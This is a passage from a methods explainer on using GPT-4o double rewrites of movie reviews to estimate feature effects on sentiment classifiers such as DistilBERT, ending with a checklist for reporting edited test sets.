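The original review's score minus the first rewrite's score is −2.0, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score. The second rewrite's score minus the first's is zero, which is correct. Across the dataset, the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

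They also tested a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using review length as the feature. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Estimates from one and two rewrites were both near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger. Rewriting twice therefore helped less than in the typo test.

Rewriting each text twice also provides a check for unintended changes. If GPT-4o had changed only the feature, the twice-rewritten texts would score about the same as the originals. A consistent difference shows that something else changed, but not what it was, and the check misses changes that don't affect this model's score.

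The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. In a cue test, the first assumption fails if a language model removes mentions of blood when it turns a horror film into a romance and adds them when it turns the romance back. Blood then appears on only one side of the comparison, and the result combines the effects of "horror" and blood. The second assumption fails if a classifier relies on genre more in sloppy reviews than in polished ones, in which case results from GPT-4o's tidy rewrites would not apply to the originals.

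Rewriting twice does not prevent wrong labels either. The second rewrite may fail to restore the original verdict, and a review that calls a film the best but gives it a 2 is still mixed. People should therefore label both versions. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 IMDb reviews twice, so checking is likely to be most of the cost.

### Checklist for reporting an edited test set

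Researchers who publish an edited test set should report the following:

- **Editing:** who or what made the edits, the exact instructions, and whether the editor could see the answers of the model under test.
- **Rejected edits:** how many edits they discarded and why. If a model made the decision, they should name it and say whether it had trained on the same dataset.
- **Label validity:** how often people who did not know the intended label chose it, how many people labeled each text, and how well they agreed. With 400 texts and an error rate of 6%, the margin of error is a little over two points.
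- **Unclear texts:** how many there were, and whether the test set includes them.
- **The cue:** how often the edit kept or removed it as intended, including other ways of expressing it.
- **Size and fluency:** the values for the edited texts, with the originals' fluency for comparison.
- **Control edits:** how the model scored on texts that the same editor had reworded without changing the cue or the label, or on texts rewritten twice.
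- **Model scores:** accuracy on the originals, on all edited texts, and separately on edited texts whose labels people had confirmed.
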